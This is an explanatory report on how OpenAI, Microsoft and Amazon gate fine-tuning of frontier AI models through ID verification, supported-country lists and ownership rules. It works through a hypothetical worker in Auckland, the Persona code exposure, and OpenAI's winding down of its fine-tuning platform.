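# Identity Checks and Country Rules for Fine-Tuning Frontier AI Models

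## What is fine-tuning access, and what can an identity check establish?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, use identity checks and country rules to restrict who can use their products. A customer may have to show a government ID, work from a country the developer allows, or have owners the developer accepts before the developer unlocks an advanced model or the tools for training it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes an existing model using the customer's own data or scoring rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began verifying organizations in April 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred majority Chinese-owned firms that September.

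### Closed models and fine-tuning

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model in seven levels, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anybody may download. At the first four levels the weights stay with the developer, and people in the field commonly call these models closed. Some closed models come only as an application, such as a chatbot. Others are offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send the model requests and use the answers. Fine-tuning access, one level further, lets the customer have the weights changed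 on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers without receiving them.

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, the customer supplies examples of the behavior it wants. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a file in which each line pairs a prompt with a correct response. The file must have at least ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file and picks a base model, and OpenAI's servers adjust the model's weights so that it produces outputs like those in the file. This takes minutes or hours. The customer then receives an identifier for the altered model and includes it in API requests to use that model.

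In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer writes a grader, a program that gives each answer a numerical score, instead of supplying fixed correct answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the servers take a prompt from the customer's file, sample several answers from the model, run the grader on each, and update the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeats with the next prompt until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. Each update is a "policy-gradient" step. The policy is the model's rule for choosing outputs, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected score.

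In OpenAI's worked example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") matches the reference. The other half comes from a second model, which rates the explanation between 0 and 1. An answer with the right label and an explanation rated 0.75 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, while the same explanation under a wrong label scores 0.375, and training shifts the model toward the first. The method doesn't work if the model never succeeds at a task, because the samples then contain no good answers to reinforce. OpenAI also screens training files automatically before a job runs. It is now winding down the whole fine-tuning platform and admits no new users, though existing users can still create jobs for the coming months.

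Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can erode the developer's safety training, while prompting leaves both unchanged. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of the chip maker NVIDIA, which restricts fine-tuning partly because a customer could use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests less often. The risk remains when the weights stay on the developer's servers, because it extends to any model for which a developer provides fine-tuning access, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

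### Country lists and know-your-customer checks

A supported-country list names the places where a developer allows use of its service. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* is a typical one. OpenAI publishes no list of excluded places, so a country is excluded if it isn't on the supported list. The list includes New Zealand and Singapore but not Russia or China. It includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions", so it can exclude part of a country.

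Such a list can work as a filter or as a contract term. According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, someone who tries to sign up or create an API key from an unlisted place gets an error message. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) permit use only in compliance with the company's policy on supported regions, so a user who gets past the filter is still in breach and can lose the account. OpenAI's list concerns where access happens, so Russia's absence from it does not by itself determine whether a Russian in Lisbon can have access.

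Know-your-customer checks come from banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces them to the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, and proposes them for companies that rent out computing power on a large scale. The provider would verify who the client is and who owns it, and assess risk by asking for documents on the planned AI project and comparing names with international watchlists.

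Ordinary account security falls well short of this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on running AI models are feasible, separates "authenticated account identity" from full regulatory know-your-customer checks. An authenticated account identity lets a platform trace each request to a customer account, but the platform may still not know who owns the company that pays the bill.

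The ID check itself sits somewhere between the two, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set out what it involves. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide it into three steps:

1. Resolution: the checker collects documents and personal details, and uses them to single out one real person.
2. Validation: the checker confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate.
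3. Verification: the checker confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the authority issued the document, for instance by comparing a selfie with the portrait.

The confidence an identity check provides depends on how much effort goes into it. At NIST's highest level, a trained agent meets the applicant in person and collects a biometric characteristic, while the lower levels allow a fully automated online check.

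The guidelines apply only to natural persons, so an organization cannot pass such a check, although one of its employees can. In the automated remote version, the checker does not control where the applicant is or what device they use. NIST also treats the question of whether the person is entitled to the service as out of scope. Even a flawless check therefore establishes only who the applicant is, and the developer needs a separate rule to decide whether to grant access.

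### Four tests

Rules summarized as "no access for country X" can depend on four different facts: where the customer is, which country issued the ID, the person's nationality, and who owns the organization.

Location is the easiest to check. The developer can look up the internet address of the connection at every request, perhaps together with a billing address or phone number, without asking for documents. But a virtual private network, which relays traffic through a server elsewhere, can make a user in one country appear to be in another. The check can also wrongly block someone who is in a supported country. OpenAI warns that people who have used the internet in an unsupported country may still see an error message after returning home, and suggests clearing the browser's cache and cookies. Even a correct location does not establish who the person is or whom they work for.

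The checker needs the document itself to establish which country issued it. *Specifications Common to all MRTDs* (machine-readable travel documents), the passport standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, treats issuing country and nationality as separate entries. They match on most passports, but they can differ. A refugee's travel document comes from the country of refuge, whose nationality the holder does not have. Uruguay has issued passports to naturalized citizens with the code of their country of birth, or of an earlier nationality, in the nationality field. Differences are more common outside passports, because states routinely issue driver's licenses and residence permits to foreigners, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* accepts both as ID. The issuing state vouches for the holder's identity, but the holder may be a citizen of another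 country and may be in a third country during the check.

Proving nationality takes stronger evidence, normally a passport, a national ID card that only citizens can get, or a certificate of citizenship. A driver's license is usually not enough. A passport's main limitation is that it doesn't show whether the holder has another one, and a dual national can choose which to present. It also doesn't show where the holder has lived for the past twenty years. Some people have no nationality to show. ICAO has codes for stateless persons, refugees, and people of unspecified nationality, including legal residents whose nationality is unknown. A developer that sorts customers by nationality has to decide how to treat these groups.

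A personal ID does not show who owns an organization, and neither does a certificate of incorporation, which shows where the founders registered the company. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) mentions firms from restricted regions that gained access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. To establish ownership, the developer needs shareholder registers or declarations of beneficial ownership (the people or firms that ultimately hold the shares) for every company in the chain of ownership.

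A firm can control a customer while holding only a minority economic stake in it. For example, if the firm owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, its economic stake in the customer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A rule therefore has to specify whether it counts economic stakes or control. Nominee shareholders and side contracts may hide control even from someone who reads the ownership register carefully, and even a complete register does not show where the staff work or what citizenship they hold.

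### One worker in Auckland

In a hypothetical case, a Russian citizen with a New Zealand residence permit works in Auckland for a company incorporated in Singapore, and a Beijing firm owns 60% of that company. A hypothetical developer supports New Zealand and Singapore but not Russia or China, and treats an organization as belonging to whichever country holds more than half of its shares.

| Test | Evidence | Answer | Outcome |
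|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address in Auckland | New Zealand | Admit |
| Country that issued the ID | New Zealand driver's license | New Zealand | Admit |
| Country that issued the ID | Russian passport | Russia | Refuse |
| Nationality | Russian passport | Russia | Refuse |
| Ownership | Singapore company's shareholder register | China, 60% | Refuse |

The test of the issuing country appears twice because its outcome depends on which ID she presents. New Zealand has issued resident visas in place of residence permits since November 29, 2010. The visa is an electronic record, with a sticker for those who ask for one, according to Immigration New Zealand's *Manage your visa and passport*. The best proof of residence is an endorsement in the holder's passport, according to the agency's *Evidence of New Zealand residence*, and her passport is Russian. If she has a New Zealand driver's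 license, she can present an ID from a supported country, but if she doesn't drive, she may have only the passport.

Singapore is not among the answers. It would count only for a developer that checked nothing beyond the certificate of incorporation and so mistook the company for a Singaporean one.

The results can also change independently. If she flies to Moscow for a week, she fails the location test, but the other three results stay the same. If she becomes a New Zealand citizen and gets a New Zealand passport, she can pass the issuing-country and nationality tests, at least if the checker does not ask about a second citizenship, but her employer still fails the ownership test. If instead the Beijing firm sells a quarter of its stake and keeps 45%, the company passes, although the Beijing firm may well remain the largest shareholder and nothing about the woman has changed. Her New Zealand-born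 colleague passes every test that concerns him personally, but under the original shareholding he cannot use the model at work either. He could use it at home on a private account. She could too, if the developer tested only location and issuing country and she had the driver's license.

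## How does OpenAI verify organizations, and what did verification unlock?

OpenAI launched organization verification in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its most advanced models and features through the API. An organization is an account on OpenAI's developer platform, and it may belong to a large company or a single developer. At launch, both went through the same check, which examined one person's ID.

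### The check at launch

Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI required a valid government-issued ID from a country its API supports, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI also warned that some organizations might not qualify. There was no minimum spend, according to *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access*, and organizations that could not verify kept access to the models they already had.

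Members of OpenAI's developer forum pieced together the procedure in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*:

1. The customer opened the organization's general settings and started the verification. OpenAI wanted a payment method on file, even from a customer with prepaid credit.
2. OpenAI sent the customer to the website of Persona, an identity-verification company with its own terms of use.
3. The customer photographed the ID with a phone or other camera. Persona did not accept an upload of an existing file.
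4. The customer took one or more selfies. In Persona's usual procedure, its software tests whether the selfie shows a live person, compares the face with the portrait on the ID, and compares the details on the ID with official databases.

This is the automated remote kind of identity check in NIST's scheme. Passing it showed that a real person with an acceptable ID was behind the account, but not whether the organization existed outside OpenAI's platform. OpenAI called the resulting status "Verified Organization", which overstated what the check established.

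In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, OpenAI said that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, and that it was adding organization verification to "mitigate unsafe use of AI" while keeping advanced models available to other developers. Press coverage also brought up suspected copying by a group linked to the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, which OpenAI did not mention in the statement.

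OpenAI did not explain how an ID check reduces misuse. Most likely, it makes bans harder to evade. A developer whose account OpenAI closes can open another with a new email address and card, but would need somebody else's ID to get the advanced models back. The 90-day limit also makes evasion harder, because one ID could verify only about four organizations a year, too few for anyone who runs accounts in bulk. The check does much less against a developer with a clean record and bad intentions, at least until OpenAI catches them.

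### Business checks and a stricter limit

By August 2026, OpenAI had expanded its check from a single ID to business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product. Advertisers, for example, need only business verification.

For business verification, the customer provides the organization's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and a description of its activities or its intended use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number, official business documents, and evidence that the applicant is authorized to apply. It may check this information against business registers and tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", which it does not define.

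This is much closer to a know-your-customer check than the 2025 version was, but the published requirements don't mention shareholders or beneficial owners. The Singapore company in the earlier example, which has a 60% owner in Beijing, could truthfully supply its name, address, registration number and line of business without disclosing that owner. OpenAI would learn about the owner only if it asked for a document that lists the shareholders, or if the undefined screening covers ownership.

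The identity part still requires an ID from a supported country. The ID must be the physical original, unexpired and undamaged, and must show a full name, a date of birth and a portrait. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots, temporary paper licenses and digital driver's licenses.

OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organization. The 2025 terms allowed a person to verify another after 90 days, but that option is absent from the 2026 wording, and OpenAI warns that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. A freelance developer who manages accounts for two clients could have verified both under the earlier terms, 90 days apart, but now someone at the second client has to verify that account.

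OpenAI's written policy on exceptions has become stricter. In 2025 its support staff wrote in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another forum thread, that manual exceptions were possible "in rare cases". On its 2026 help page, OpenAI rules out manual overrides and further details about a decision. Some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, and the notice they receive will explain how. Everyone else keeps their existing access. OpenAI had adopted this wording by June 2026 and had not changed it by October.

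Approval for one product also does not necessarily carry over to another, and some products require a separate review. For example, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* tells individual members of Daybreak, the company's access program for cybersecurity work, to check their hardware security keys and subscription plan as well as their identity verification.

### Models and features behind the check

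The 2026 help page doesn't name any models, but OpenAI's launch notices, documentation and error messages do. Several of these survive only as quotations by customers and news sites. The features that OpenAI withheld included streaming, in which the API sends an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it, and reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of the intermediate steps a reasoning model took to reach its answer. A reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem before answering.

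| Model or feature | When | What OpenAI withheld from unverified organizations |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | All use in usage tiers 1–3; streaming and reasoning summaries in every tier |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | All use for some developers; reasoning summaries |
| gpt-image-1 | April 2025 | All use for some developers |
| RFT on o4-mini | May 2025 | All use |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Streaming and reasoning summaries |
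| GPT Image models | 2026 | All use for some developers |

The usage tiers ranked API customers from 1 to 5, largely by how much they had spent. When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it announced only that "some developers" would have to verify, in a passage reproduced by the technology site iClarified. According to OpenAI's help page, as a customer quoted it in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, o3 and its stronger version o3-pro were open to tiers 4 and 5 "with some exceptions", and customers in tiers 1–3 could get them by verifying.

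Organizations that spent enough could therefore get access without showing ID, though not reliably. OpenAI's support staff said in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* that unverified access depended on belonging to "trust groups", typically organizations in tiers 4 and 5 that also met requirements such as account maturity and a good billing record. Even in those tiers, customers had to verify to stream o3's answers. The help page, quoted in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, listed o3 streaming and reasoning summaries as the features verification would add.

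OpenAI's *Image generation API* is again vague about who must verify to use the image model gpt-image-1, stating that some developers may need to. Spending did not help at least one developer, a tier 5 customer who posted OpenAI's refusal in *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*. OpenAI's current documentation, *Image generation*, still warns that customers may have to verify before using GPT Image models. The exemption for tiers 4 and 5 has no obvious counterpart today, because in October 2026 OpenAI replaced the five tiers with three, called Build, Launch and Grow.

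Fine-tuning came under the same requirement in May 2025, when OpenAI's Sharma announced in *Fine-tuning updates* that verified organizations could start using RFT on o4-mini. Until then, only customers in a trial announced the previous December could fine-tune OpenAI's reasoning models. One trial participant, the tax and accounting company Accordance, reported a 40% improvement in performance on its own tasks, though Sharma doesn't explain how the company measured it. OpenAI also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their training data with it.

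In the same post, Sharma opened supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, without requiring ID. Customers therefore needed ID to train a reasoning model with a grader, but not to fine-tune an ordinary model on examples. A forum member who did not want to hand over a government ID thanked him for the nano release and regretted missing out on grader-based training. OpenAI has since begun to close its entire fine-tuning service, so verified organizations are losing access to grader-based training.

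With GPT-5, OpenAI narrowed the requirement, letting unverified organizations use the model but not stream its output. Customers complained about this in *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*. The error message, quoted by a customer in *Need help with verification to access GPT-5 via an API*, included an instruction to verify but no reason. A reply in *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?* contains a matching message for reasoning summaries.

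The rule on streaming is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated reason. Unverified customers received the same text as verified ones, only all at once and a little later, so the restriction did not keep dangerous answers from anyone. The rule may still have had a safety purpose, since a company that doesn't stream an answer can inspect all of it before sending any. OpenAI did not give that explanation in the messages customers saw. Reasoning summaries, by contrast, contain information that is not in the answer and that a competitor might want.

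### Issuing country or nationality?

Under OpenAI's published terms, verification depends on which country issued the ID. OpenAI accepts employment authorization cards, which, like residence permits, are issued to foreigners. The worker in Auckland would therefore pass verification with her New Zealand driver's license but not with her Russian passport.

The help page does say the ID must "be issued by your country's government". That line makes more sense if "your country" includes the country where the applicant lives, or if OpenAI only meant to exclude student cards and company badges. A strict reader could take "your country" to mean the country of citizenship, but OpenAI accepts residence permits, which the holder's country of citizenship never issues.

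Neither OpenAI's list of supported countries nor its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mentions nationality. The list concerns only location. The second text explains that OpenAI sometimes requests an ID to make sure that users "are eligible to use our services" and that it makes no exceptions, but it does not define eligibility.

That is weaker than a promise to disregard nationality. A passport shows the holder's nationality, and a residence permit usually does too, so the checker often sees it. Because OpenAI does not explain individual refusals, a rejected applicant could not tell whether the cause was an unpublished nationality rule or a blurred photograph.

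A forum member asked in *Organization Verification Policy* whether a Russian ID made someone ineligible regardless of where they were. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread. Another member had found that Persona's system has a category for Russian internal passports, but this shows only that Persona can process the document, not that OpenAI accepts it. Similarly, the figure of over 200 countries in *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* may well describe the IDs that Persona can read rather than those OpenAI accepts.

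A valid ID is also not enough. According to support staff in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, an organization that "trips an integrity flag" should expect the message "unable to verify", even if its ID and usage tier are in order. The outcome therefore depends partly on the account's history, regardless of the country on the ID. OpenAI hasn't published what raises such a flag.

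### Persona and the exposed code

Persona was working for OpenAI well before organization verification began. In an undated case study, Persona says that OpenAI, which then had 100 million active users, wanted to keep out people under international sanctions without slowing down registration. Asking everyone for an ID seemed excessive, so Persona checked each new user against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists in the background, which took about 18 milliseconds. Jake Brill, who led product work for OpenAI's integrity team, was already considering asking developers to prove their identity and looking up businesses in a registry as a next step. OpenAI's later ID and business checks follow that plan fairly closely.

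On February 16, 2026, three security researchers reported finding readable source code for Persona's dashboard on a public server. According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), Persona's software can perform 269 distinct checks. Besides comparing a selfie with a passport, it can use facial recognition to compare people with watchlists, identify politically exposed persons (officeholders and others whose position makes corruption a particular risk), and search for "adverse media" in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. It then assigns scores for risk and similarity.

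Persona disputed what this meant, but not that the code existed. Neal Harris, its director of security, wrote that the server was a test system with no customer data and that browsers download the same code, in compressed form, whenever someone visits Persona's dashboard. Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report, according to the timeline in Harris's *Post-incident review* (2026). He conceded that the company had lacked a clear policy on such files. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that clients choose from the 269 checks, and Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses them all (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

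The researchers had also found a server named openai-watchlistdb, which public certificate records show has been in operation since November 2023. *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) includes emails about it between one of the three researchers and Song. Song states that the service compares only a name, a birthdate and a country with public sanctions and warning lists, that it stores nothing, and that its code contains no biometric processing. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* had reported an allegation that Persona passes OpenAI's data to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. Song denies this too. The researcher could confirm the server's name and dates from public records but could not check Song's statements.

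Song's answers about the watchlist service are specific, but he did not list which of the 269 checks Persona runs for organization verification, which involves an ID and possibly a selfie. He also did not explain what makes a face "suspicious" in one of the checks named in the code. OpenAI's job notice for a *Manager, Third Party Risk Management (GTM)* lists adverse-media review and work on systems such as Persona, as well as sanctions screening of customers, but does not connect these duties to organization verification.

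In his emails, Song did not specify whether "country" in the watchlist comparison means residence, nationality or something else, which affects who gets wrongly stopped. He wrote that across Persona's customers, more than 99% of matches with watchlists and lists of politically exposed persons are false, meaning that the person checked is not the person on the list. Twenty entries, presumably with common names, account for over 40% of the false matches. These figures are not specific to OpenAI. According to Persona's case study, OpenAI adjusted its matching rules before adopting the service, which cut the number of matches by more than 40%.

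According to the emails, Persona lets its clients keep data for up to three years, and Song said OpenAI's limit was one year.

### Accounts of failed checks

Neither OpenAI nor Persona has published how often organization verification fails. The many complaints on OpenAI's forum show how the procedure can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate because people whose check went smoothly have little reason to post. One person who did, in *New GPT Image Model in the API*, finished in less than a minute and found the check only slightly more intrusive than showing an ID in a shop.

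Many of the early posts describe technical faults that kept customers from completing verification. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a customer whose license photo was blurry tried to start again, but OpenAI's page kept producing the same expired link. Persona's support staff referred customers back to OpenAI. Some customers had already bought credit for o3 and could not use it on that model. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI staff acknowledged part of the problem, writing that some recently upgraded organizations had been unable to start or finish verification.

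Others ran into the limit on reusing an ID. One customer in that thread verified his personal account first and then couldn't verify his company's account, which was the one that needed the new models. OpenAI's staff told him to use a different ID or wait 90 days. Under the 2026 wording, waiting might not have helped him.

Some users had trouble with the ID or the face check. One man believed that Persona had rejected his valid ID because he had aged in the 12 years since the photograph, and he wrote that he had sent OpenAI his company's articles of incorporation several times. OpenAI's staff then investigated and found that the organization had been approved on August 11. ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of the physical ID and then found that verification was no longer available to his organization. In April, *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026) blamed a lockout on software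 that misread the language of the ID. OpenAI's support had confirmed to this customer that the system did not allow another attempt.

Some customers never tried to get verified because they objected to giving a private company their ID and an image of their face. One of them argued in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that verification broke an Oregon law on driver's licenses. The statute, as he quoted it, lets a business scan a license electronically to verify the identity of someone who pays by card, but forbids the business to store or share the scanned information. Commenters in the thread did not settle whether photographing a license for Persona counts as such a scan.

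## Where can organizations still fine-tune frontier models, and under what country rules?

As of December 2026, OpenAI accepts no new fine-tuning customers, and existing customers have about a month left to train models. Microsoft's cloud still offers more fine-tuning options, including OpenAI's GPT-5 by invitation and Microsoft's own newest models for a small group of companies.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

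OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped organizations that had never fine-tuned a model from creating fine-tuning jobs. On July 2, it extended this restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The restriction will apply to all remaining customers from January 6, 2027.

These steps depend on an organization's past use, not on whether it has verified its identity. An unverified organization that had tuned an ordinary model and kept using it could continue fine-tuning, but a verified one that had not run a fine-tuning job by May 7 could no longer start.

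Reinforcement fine-tuning ended sooner. OpenAI offered it only on o4-mini, and set a retirement date for that model on April 22, 2026, about two weeks before closing fine-tuning to new customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for o4-mini and all customer-tuned versions of it. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* called this date "the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed". OpenAI recommends replacing a tuned o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model that has none of the customer's training.

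That leaves supervised fine-tuning, probably only of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI will retire both models and their tuned versions on January 14, 2027, so a model that a customer trains on the last permitted day will work for about a week. OpenAI announced this on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. A participant in the forum thread had expected six months for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's list does not include a reason for the shorter notice.

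OpenAI's timetable doesn't explain the withdrawal as a whole either. One forum member guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power and might bring fine-tuning back once its new data centers were running, but nothing in the timetable supports this.

### Why a tuned model depends on its base

A customer cannot keep a tuned OpenAI model by moving it to another provider, because OpenAI never gave the customer the weights. The customer can reuse the training examples and the grader elsewhere, but must pay to train again on a different base model.

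The fine-tuning method many providers use also ties the result to the base model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the method Microsoft uses, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, called matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the tuned model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. This makes training cheaper, but B and A are only a correction to W and do nothing without it.

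Deleting the base model therefore disables every such correction to it. But a provider can withdraw a model from general use without deleting the base. Microsoft keeps the base weights of several OpenAI models running for fine-tuning customers for about a year after everyone else has lost access. OpenAI has chosen to end tuned models on the same day as their base, though the technology doesn't require it.

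### The same models on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft Foundry, a platform on its Azure cloud, and sets its own dates for retiring them there. The table compares OpenAI's dates with the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026.

| Base model | OpenAI: tuned versions stop | Foundry: existing customers can train until at least | Foundry: tuned versions stop |
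|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | April 16, 2027 | October 16, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |

Microsoft has used these differences to attract customers. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in February 2026 that Foundry would be the only place to fine-tune those two models from April, and invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and existing code. They had until March 31 to sign up. In April, Microsoft (2026) let customers start reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini from 13 Azure regions at lower prices, three weeks before OpenAI turned new customers away.

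An Azure region is the location of a data center, which is different from a supported country. The 13 regions include eastern Australia, Poland and Sweden, but not New Zealand. A customer in Auckland could still have run a job in Australia, because the region determines where the computing happens, not who may order it.

Organizations that were not already customers can no longer fine-tune most of these models. Their access to training was due to end when each base model retired, in the first half of October 2026. For models it is retiring, Microsoft defines an existing customer as an Azure subscription that has previously deployed that exact version of the model. A subscription is a billing account, and a company may have dozens. A new subscription does not inherit access from the company's others. Microsoft does not repeat this definition in its fine-tuning schedule, but if it applies there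 too, one department may be able to train o4-mini until spring while another in the same company cannot.

GPT-5 is the most capable OpenAI model that Foundry's documentation lists for fine-tuning. Microsoft first offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) moved it to "gated GA" (general availability), which means that Microsoft supports the feature as a finished product but customers need an invitation to use it. They request one through their Microsoft account team, according to Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft does not publish its criteria for inviting customers.

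Even invited customers are not training a frontier model by current standards. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will remove it from its own API on December 11, 2026, recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Under the June schedule, GPT-5 will stay on Foundry until at least February 2027.

### Open-weight models

Customers can also use Foundry to fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, Microsoft listed four: Ministral-3B from the French company Mistral, Qwen-32B from China's Alibaba, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. All four were in public preview, an open trial that customers can join without an invitation, and supported only supervised fine-tuning.

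Foundry offers many more models than it lets customers fine-tune. By June its catalog also included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, two newer Chinese models, and several of Anthropic's Claude models, but none of these was on the May list of models that customers could tune. That list may have grown since. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft put Programmed Training into public preview. In *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Brady (2026) reports that the customer writes the training loop and Foundry runs the hardware. This gives the customer more control than a standard fine-tuning job, in which the provider writes the loop. Brady's summary does not list the models that customers can train this way.

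Amazon's equivalent platform, Bedrock, offers reinforcement fine-tuning of open-weight models. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes a service that accepts the same commands as OpenAI's. The customer uploads a training file and points the job to a grader, a small program that runs in the customer's own Amazon account. Bedrock then trains the model and saves intermediate versions, which the customer can test before choosing one. A team could move software written for OpenAI's service to Bedrock with modest changes, though it would have to repackage the grader. One sample command names GPT-4o mini, a closed model, but this is poor evidence that Bedrock tunes OpenAI's closed models, because AWS most likely copied the line from OpenAI's documentation.

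### Customer checks compared

The next table sets these offers side by side. "Not established" means that the provider may or may not have such a rule.

| Provider and offer | Most capable model customers can tune | Who gets access | Identity check | Country or ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Recently active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | ID for RFT while it lasted; not established for GPT-4.1 | Supported-country list; no published ownership rule |
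| Microsoft Foundry, GPT-5 | GPT-5 | By invitation | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft Foundry, older OpenAI models | o4-mini | Existing customers only | None among the listed prerequisites | Not established |
| Microsoft Foundry, open-weight models | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the largest | Self-serve | None among the listed prerequisites | Not established |
| Microsoft, its own MAI models | MAI Code 2 Flash is the newest with reported results | By negotiation | Not established | Not established; licensed weights run only in Azure |
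| Amazon Bedrock | Open-weight models; the most capable is not established | Self-serve through an API | Not established | Not established |
| Google Cloud | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Specialist hosts of open-weight models | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Microsoft's fine-tuning guide lists three prerequisites: an Azure subscription, a Foundry project and a suitable role. The customer's own administrator grants the role, so it reveals nothing to Microsoft about the company. The guide does not mention government ID, the customer's country or the company's owner. Microsoft may still check some of these when a customer opens the subscription, and payment details would often reveal a billing country.

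Microsoft differed most clearly from OpenAI on o4-mini, for which it offered the same grader-based training but did not list OpenAI's "Verified Organization" status as a prerequisite. It seems that a developer who didn't want to photograph a passport for Persona could have used Azure instead, at least until October. If OpenAI introduced the ID check because grader-based training is risky, this was a sizable gap, unless Microsoft's ordinary customer checks were just as strict.

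Microsoft checks what customers teach a model, in the same way for every customer. Its 2025 guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, describes automated screening of training files, similar to OpenAI's screening. Foundry also runs safety evaluations before it releases a version from a paused job. It automatically pauses a reinforcement job that has cost $5,000, but this protects the customer's budget, and the customer can resume the job.

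### Negotiated customization

Microsoft offers some customers customization of its newest closed models. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* announced a private preview in which its engineers use reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a customer's data and working methods, within the customer's own security and compliance boundary. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes training environments, open only to the customer, in which a model learns from the sequence of steps that completed real tasks.

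In November, Microsoft went further and began licensing the weights of its MAI models, which it develops itself. Licensees may run them only in Azure (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*), so they remain closed in practice despite the license. According to Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, the licenses are at first available only through "Frontier Company engagements", and Microsoft asks interested companies to contact their Microsoft account team.

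These models differ in how close they are to the frontier. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 is 98% as good at coding as GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% as good as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at a much lower price. The smaller MAI Code 2 Flash matches GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-4o mini. Most customers who describe their results tuned the smaller model.

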